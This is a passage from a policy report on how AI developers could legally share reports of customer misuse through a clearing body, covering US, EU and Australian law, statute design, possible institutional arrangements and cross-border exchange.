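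Hersman suggests reducing the risk by combining anonymised data inside the central body, so that companies don't exchange it directly. That works for studying trends but not for matching people. To match people, the body would have to tell each developer only about its own customers. Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue over a plan, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

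### The 2015 cybersecurity law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing American developers have to a safe harbour for misuse reports. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with each other and the government despite other laws, including the Stored Communications Act. It protects them from lawsuits for doing so if they follow its procedures, and largely exempts the sharing from competition law. Companies must first remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat. This usually includes victims' names, though they can keep an attacker's email address.

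The definition in U.S. Code (2024) covers information needed to describe or identify things like malicious reconnaissance, security flaws and ways of defeating security controls. The threat must be to an information system or the data in it. The act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, and breaking those terms is the stated reason for many bans.

No court has applied the definition to a developer's misuse reports, so the answers below are only estimates:

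| What the developer wants to share | Does the 2015 act cover it? |
|---|---|
| Malware and server addresses from an extortion group | Yes |
| Network addresses used by a thief with stolen API keys | Yes |
| The web address of a fake bank login page | Probably |
| Fake accounts used to copy a model | Arguable; it depends on whether this is unauthorised access or only a breach of terms |
| Wording that gets round a model's refusals | Arguable; a refusal may not count as a security control |
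| Accounts behind fake dating profiles or political posts | Probably not |
| A user planning dangerous biology experiments | No, unless they also attack a computer system |
| A threat to shoot someone | No |

The act would therefore protect most reports of hacking but very few others. Even when it applies, it doesn't allow companies to organise a boycott or exchange customer lists.

It is also close to expiring. The original act lapsed on 30 September 2025. President Trump signed a law on 3 February 2026 that renewed it retroactively until the end of September, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that a stopgap funding bill then moved the date to 11 December.

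Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported in early November that the House version of the annual defence bill would renew the law for ten years but the Senate version would not. Thirty-five business groups want the longer renewal, and senior officials in the Trump administration have asked for a renewal without conditions. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, is holding out for limits on the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

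The dispute affects the AI proposal even though it has little to do with whether sharing works. A developer deciding whether to report someone during a lapse could not have known that Congress would later restore the developer's protection.

### Weapons information

American export controls cover technical information as well as goods. Showing controlled information to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. If a customer gets a model to write detailed instructions for producing a controlled pathogen, a developer that copies those instructions into a report may be exporting them to whoever reads it.

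Publicly available information is mostly exempt, but a developer can't always tell whether a model has combined public facts into something new. Hersman warns that companies could face civil and even criminal penalties for sharing controlled findings, so staying silent is often safer. She thinks Congress may have to change the rules, although a formal body could help by clarifying who may receive which findings.

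The problem is avoidable for most misuse reports, because an analyst can match accounts using a sentence such as "the user asked how to make a virus spread more easily", without seeing the model's answer. The developer could keep the full text until an authorised specialist comes to read it. A clearing body with foreign members or staff would need to be especially strict.

### Europe and Australia

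The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any personal information in a misuse report, such as a phone number. A developer needs a legal basis to share it. Preventing fraud can be a legitimate interest, which is one such basis, so a single, well-founded report might already be lawful.

A permanent file of suspects is harder to justify. The GDPR allows organisations to process data about criminal offences only under the control of an official authority or where a specific law permits it. People also have a right to know who holds their data, so a secret file would need an exemption. A clearing body that started work in Europe without these legal permissions could end up like TMNL.

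The GDPR also restricts transfers to countries outside the EU, which makes it harder to send the report to an American clearing body. The European Commission's 2023 decision on the United States lets data go to American companies that have signed up to a set of privacy rules, but most charities and government agencies can't sign up. Developers could use standard contracts or, occasionally, an exception for important public interests, but neither suits daily reports very well. A European clearing body that told its American counterpart only about matches would transfer much less data. Larkfield's customer used a British phone number, so the UK's similar rules might apply to that report.

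Europe is ahead of the United States in one respect. Van Dort notes that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell the authorities promptly about suspected serious threats to someone's life or safety. The duty applies to services that host users' content, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as one.

Australia's Privacy Act is more flexible. An organisation may disclose personal information if it suspects serious wrongdoing connected with its own activities and reasonably believes that disclosure is necessary to deal with it. A developer could probably use this to report a customer it suspects of fraud. A developer that sends the report overseas generally remains responsible for what the recipient does with the information, so it would want a contract with the clearing body.

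Australian companies can also ask the competition regulator to authorise an arrangement in advance, which it can do if the public benefit outweighs the harm to competition. Authorisation also protects them from private lawsuits, unlike an American business review letter.

### Reports as evidence against the developer

Suppose Larkfield bans the three accounts on 10 November, reports them on the 12th and misses a fourth. On the 20th, someone uses the fourth account to help empty a pensioner's savings account. Her lawyer could use the report to prove that Larkfield knew about the fraud eight days before she lost her money, and her case would be harder if Larkfield had written nothing down.

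Regulators could use reports in the same way. A developer that reports 500 cases of attempted bioweapons research may look more dangerous than a competitor that never searched for any. Hersman therefore wants a firewall that stops agencies from using what companies share to punish them. The 2015 act similarly bars governments from using shared indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities.

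A complete shield would go too far, because a reckless developer could hide evidence of its own negligence by putting it in a report. The rule for banks is a good compromise, because it keeps the report secret but not the underlying account records. Under a similar rule, the pensioner's lawyer could still ask Larkfield for its logs.

Warnings create a similar problem for the companies that receive them. If Otterby learns of the fraud and does nothing, a later victim may sue it. Under the 2015 act, companies have no duty to act on an indicator they receive. Copying that rule would encourage developers to join, but some might then ignore the warnings. It would be better to protect only developers that review a warning within, say, three working days.

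### What a statute would need

Developers could share malware and web domains under existing law, while the 2015 act lasts. To compare suspected customers across all kinds of misuse, they would need a new statute with roughly these provisions:

1. A definition of reportable misuse, limited to listed serious harms. De Mello Barreto would start with biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Fraud and influence operations make up much of the known multi-provider misuse, but adding them would make the law harder to defend, particularly where political speech is involved.
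2. A statement that developers have no duty to scan conversations, so that courts treat their own monitoring as private.
3. Permission to send identifiers and short excerpts to the clearing body despite the Stored Communications Act, with a ban on sending conversations in bulk. An employee would have to read each excerpt first.
4. A requirement that the body obtain a subpoena for further account details and a warrant for further conversations, except in emergencies.
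5. A safe harbour for reports made in good faith. It should not cover a developer that knowingly files a false report or doesn't check the facts. The protection for banks is broader.
6. An exemption from competition law for sharing through the body. It should exclude prices, product plans and any agreement to ban customers jointly.
7. Secrecy for the reports, and a ban on using them against the developer that filed them. Courts and regulators would keep their usual access to the underlying records.
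8. Limits on what the police may do with a report. De Mello Barreto suggests that they should not be able to use it for lesser offences they happen to discover.
9. Authority to receive export-controlled information, restricted to named staff with the necessary clearance.
10. Conditions for exchanging data with foreign bodies, including a rule that they receive matches and not the whole database.
11. Deadlines for deleting reports, a way to correct them, and a right for users to sue if someone discloses their data improperly.
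12. Penalties, if reporting is compulsory. The child-safety law starts with fines of up to $850,000 for the largest companies. To discourage defensive reporting, repeated careless reports should also cost something.
13. No expiry date for the protection of reports that developers have already filed. Congress could still make the programme itself temporary.

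## Who should run the body

Any such statute would have to say who receives the reports. There are four plausible arrangements:

- A government unit, like FinCEN or AUSTRAC, can demand information by law and look up police records.
- A non-profit with a statutory role is a private organisation that a law names as the recipient, as American law does with NCMEC.
- An industry association, like the Frontier Model Forum, belongs to the developers themselves.
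- In a network, developers query one another directly and nobody keeps a central file. American banks work this way when they ask each other about a customer.

### What others have proposed

Most of the published proposals favour a government body, but few of them would try to match users.

Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, wants her AI Threat Fusion Center to pass classified information in both directions between AI developers and intelligence agencies, starting with biological weapons. Developers can see what suspicious users ask their models, while intelligence agencies know what foreign weapons programmes are looking for. Staff with security clearances would combine the two, test models in secret and write less sensitive versions for company employees without clearance. The center would stay separate from domestic law enforcement, and nobody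 could use the companies' information to punish them or to prosecute anyone. The center could learn how a group misuses AI but could not trace or stop its members, because it would have no identifiable user logs and no way to refer cases to the police.

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, a "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. The office would combine classified intelligence with what the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation learns from developers and outside testers. The memo also suggests an exchange in which large model and cloud companies would detect and stop AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. This would probably involve comparing accounts or network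 addresses, although the memo doesn't go into this.

The institute's earlier proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), is for developers, testers and whistleblowers to tell a government coordinator when a model shows a dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens. The coordinator would pass the report to agencies that can prepare a defence. The paper lists FinCEN among its precedents, but the reports it proposes would describe a model and its test results, not customers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the idea to models that developers use only internally.

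The White House has given the second arrangement some attention. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that officials were reviewing a plan based on FINRA, a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed body would check models before release, a different job from collecting misuse reports. De Mello Barreto comes closer to cross-matching, arguing for central reporting because banned users can move to another model. He offers NCMEC as one example to follow.

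CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could pass information between its members and act as their contact point for national security agencies. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up an information-sharing centre. They point out that the centre in the Trump administration's plan would serve infrastructure companies that use AI, but not the companies that make it.

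| Proposal | Arrangement | What it would receive | Would it match users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman's fusion center | Government, with companies sharing in its governance | Patterns of suspicious behaviour, risky prompts, test results | No |
| Rosen and Covino's fusion point | Government | Intelligence and information on AI risks | No |
| Rosen and Covino's cyber exchange | Association or network | Signs of AI agents attacking computers | Possibly |
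| O'Brien and colleagues' coordinator | Government, or a non-profit as second choice | Evidence of dangerous abilities | No |
| FINRA-like watchdog | Non-profit with a statutory role | Models to check | No |
| De Mello Barreto's central reporting | Government or non-profit | Suspicious users and blocked attempts | Probably |
| Banerjee and Aarne's sharing centre | Association that the government sets up | Incidents and profiles of attackers | Only attackers on AI companies, if any |

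### One case under each arrangement

Suppose Larkfield AI bans a man on 1 March for writing ransomware aimed at dental clinics. The next day he opens an account with Otterby, using the same phone number but a new payment card. On 11 March he opens another with Fenwick, a small fictional developer, using a new phone number and the card he gave Otterby. He asks Otterby's model how to scan a network for outdated software, and asks Fenwick's to write a firm letter demanding payment. He attacks a clinic on 15 March, and neither company would have become suspicious on its own beforehand.

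The Larkfield and Fenwick accounts share no details, so the only link between them is through Otterby. Assume that Larkfield needs two days to write up the case, reviewing an account takes three days, and a company has five days to answer a legal demand. The non-profit and the association each keep a list of suspicious phone numbers and cards, which developers check against new and existing accounts.

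| Arrangement | Who finds the other accounts, and when | What data has moved | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government unit | Otterby answers a demand about the phone by 8 March; Fenwick answers one about the card by 13 March | Details of all three accounts, to a file the police can search | With a 30-day deadline, Larkfield's report might arrive two weeks after the attack |
| Non-profit | Otterby by 6 March; Fenwick by 14 March | Reports to the non-profit; phone and card to every developer using the list | Larkfield may leave out the phone number, or Fenwick may not check the list |
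| Industry association | Otterby by 6 March; Fenwick never | Phone and card to every member | Fenwick isn't a member, and nobody has to tell the police |
| Network | Otterby by 6 March; Fenwick never | Answers to questions about one phone and one card | Otterby asks Fenwick about the card on 6 March, five days too early |

The dates hold only if these assumptions are roughly realistic. A government unit could also keep a warning list, which would make it as fast as the non-profit. But if developers faced a penalty for not checking the list, a court might treat each check as a government search. The two failures at Fenwick are easier to fix. The association could let any developer use its list, and software could repeat the network's queries every day.

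When the clinic reports the attack, a government analyst with access to police records can connect it to the three accounts, an advantage that is hard to copy. The network moves the least data about people who turn out to be innocent. If the card came from a reseller, a shared list would flag the reseller's other customers at every company that checked the list.

None of the four would find the man from these details if he changed both his phone number and his card each time.

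### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

Under a voluntary scheme, a developer can benefit from other companies' warnings without sending any. Suppose a report costs $1,000 in staff time and saves five other developers $400 each. They save $2,000 in total, but the company that wrote the report gains nothing. Six companies can probably deal with this by cutting off a member that never contributes, but fifty would find it harder to keep track of who contributes. Even a fair exchange between developers would produce too few reports, because much of the benefit goes to outsiders such as the clinic.

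Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's FIU, sees the same difficulty in AI safety generally. In *The Pope and Anthropic agree*, she argues that a company which holds back while its rivals don't has "simply lost ground". The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing with the American government to become inadequate as companies have more to lose from openness, and it wants officials to prepare a plan for making sharing compulsory.

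Some evidence suggests that voluntary sharing has limits. *FLARE-AI* (2026) found little sign that developers pass reports of model flaws to competitors, even when the competitors' models may have the same flaw. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored xAI 25 percent for information sharing, partly because the company said only that it "may" give unredacted safety information to government agencies and outside testers. Neither finding covers sharing information about suspicious customers, which companies may handle differently.

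Compulsion causes problems besides defensive reporting. O'Brien and colleagues write that companies avoid telling the government about dangerous abilities because they fear leaks, lost trade secrets, damage to their reputation and legal penalties. Recent events have probably made companies more reluctant. On 12 June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to take down two models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow, and Anthropic restored them on 30 June. Hersman thinks trust between the two sides is now low. A developer might well hesitate to report a customer who got past its safeguards if the report could lead to a similar order.

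One answer is to give the reports to an agency that doesn't regulate the developers. But AUSTRAC can act on missing reports because it is a regulator. A compromise would be for one agency to receive the reports and another to check that developers file them, without using the contents against the developers. O'Brien and colleagues also describe a contract in which a company promises accurate reports and the government promises to limit how it uses them.

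Small developers are a difficult case. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that sweeping rules for an AI incident database would be a burden and collect unnecessary information. Exempting small companies would avoid some of that, but it would also let banned users know which companies they could move to.

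*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that thresholds should follow from a policy's purpose, and mentions computing power and user numbers as possible measures. Computing power is a poor measure here, because a fraudster doesn't need the largest model. A small developer could have the lighter duty of checking the warning list and using a short form to report the few grave cases it discovers.

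The best arrangement is probably a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes a duty to report defined incidents to an independent outside body. For misuse, the duty could cover a short list of grave harms that an employee has already identified, and everything else could be reported voluntarily.

### Do a few developers need a centre?

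FinCEN receives reports from about 335,000 firms, which could never make separate arrangements with each other. Frontier AI has far fewer companies. Linking every pair of n developers would take n(n − 1)/2 bilateral agreements, whereas a central body needs only one agreement with each developer.

| Developers | Bilateral agreements | Agreements with a central body |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
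| 50 | 1,225 | 50 |

Linking every pair of the Frontier Model Forum's six members would take fifteen agreements, which is manageable, and the members avoided this by signing a single agreement together. The number of agreements needed is therefore a weak argument for a central body if only the largest developers take part.

The case for a central body becomes stronger when cloud companies, resellers and small developers take part, since some of them hold the only useful records. Fifty companies could still sign one contract without a central body, but a developer with a question would have to send it to the 49 others. Unless the question was encrypted, all of them would learn whom the developer suspected.

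A small network might still cover most misuse. Five companies send more than three-quarters of the reports NCMEC receives, and AI use may be similarly concentrated. But people who have lost their accounts at the large developers are more likely than most to try a small one.

Whatever the number of links, a centre can also employ analysts who don't work for a competitor, deal with the police and correct mistakes in one place. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that their coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, mostly from five to ten companies, which is at least $8,000 per report. At that rate, 20,000 misuse reports would cost $160 million, so a clearing body would have to use software for most of the comparing and have people read only the likely matches.

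### Working across borders

The man who attacked the clinic might live in one country and use AI systems from developers in two others. FIUs handle such cases through the Egmont Group, which had 186 members by July 2026, according to Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont Plenary, Baku, Azerbaijan Co-Chairs' Statement* (2026). The group is itself a network of the fourth kind, in which each country keeps its own reports and one FIU asks another for help over a secure system. Its members form 17,205 possible pairs, so common rules save a lot of negotiation. Some members still sign bilateral memorandums, including 33 at the July meeting.

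The binding rules are in Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025). Suppose Otterby is British, and that Britain and the United States each have a clearing body that follows them:

1. The American body describes the case, explains the link to Britain and says how it will use the answer. It shouldn't send the same request to a long list of countries without explaining why each is relevant.
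2. The British body searches as it would for a case of its own. The rules encourage at least an interim reply within 30 business days.
3. The American body may use the answer only for the purpose it gave. It needs consent to pass the answer to the police, but may assume consent for any authority it named in the request unless the British body refuses.
4. The British body may refuse if, for example, the Americans can't keep the information safe or never help in return. It has to give its reasons.

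Thirty business days is about six weeks, but the man attacked the clinic two weeks after his ban. The rules allow urgent requests with shorter deadlines, and a clearing body for AI would probably need to make such requests routine in hacking cases.

The rule on consent also affects how a country stores the data. In some countries, other agencies can search the FIU's database directly, as hundreds can in the United States. The FIU must then store foreign information so that those agencies can see it only on the sender's terms.

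The Egmont Group can punish members that break its rules. AMLP Forum's *Egmont Group Issues Statement on FIU Colombia* reports that the group suspended Colombia's access to its secure system after an unauthorised disclosure of another member's information. In July 2025 the group made operational independence a formal requirement. Independence would matter at least as much for AI misuse reports, because a government could call a critic's political writing misuse and ask other countries to identify the author.

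Egmont's members are moving towards exchanging information more automatically. Egmont Group's *2026 Egmont WG RG Meetings Arusha Tanzania Chairs Statement* (2026) mentions progress on adding data matching to the secure system. According to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* (2026), the group's next strategic plan could require members to share more systematically. National clearing bodies for AI could build in encrypted matching from the start and send a formal request only after a match.

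FIUs can work together partly because the FATF has given them common standards. There are no equivalent standards for AI misuse, and a political post that counts as foreign interference in one country may be lawful in another. Wagman proposes a framework for AI like the FATF's, with shared norms, expert reviews and consequences for countries and companies that don't comply. Mehta suggests that national bodies use a common reporting format and recognise each other's work.

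Hersman thinks a fully joint organisation would take too long to negotiate. She would build on existing links between American and British AI institutes and perhaps add Australia, Canada and New Zealand later. This is a realistic start because these countries already share intelligence, but it would not bring in reports from Chinese developers. Wagman considers an understanding between the United States and China essential for her wider framework. An understanding on misuse reports could begin with a few crimes that both governments want to stop, such as fraud and ransomware.
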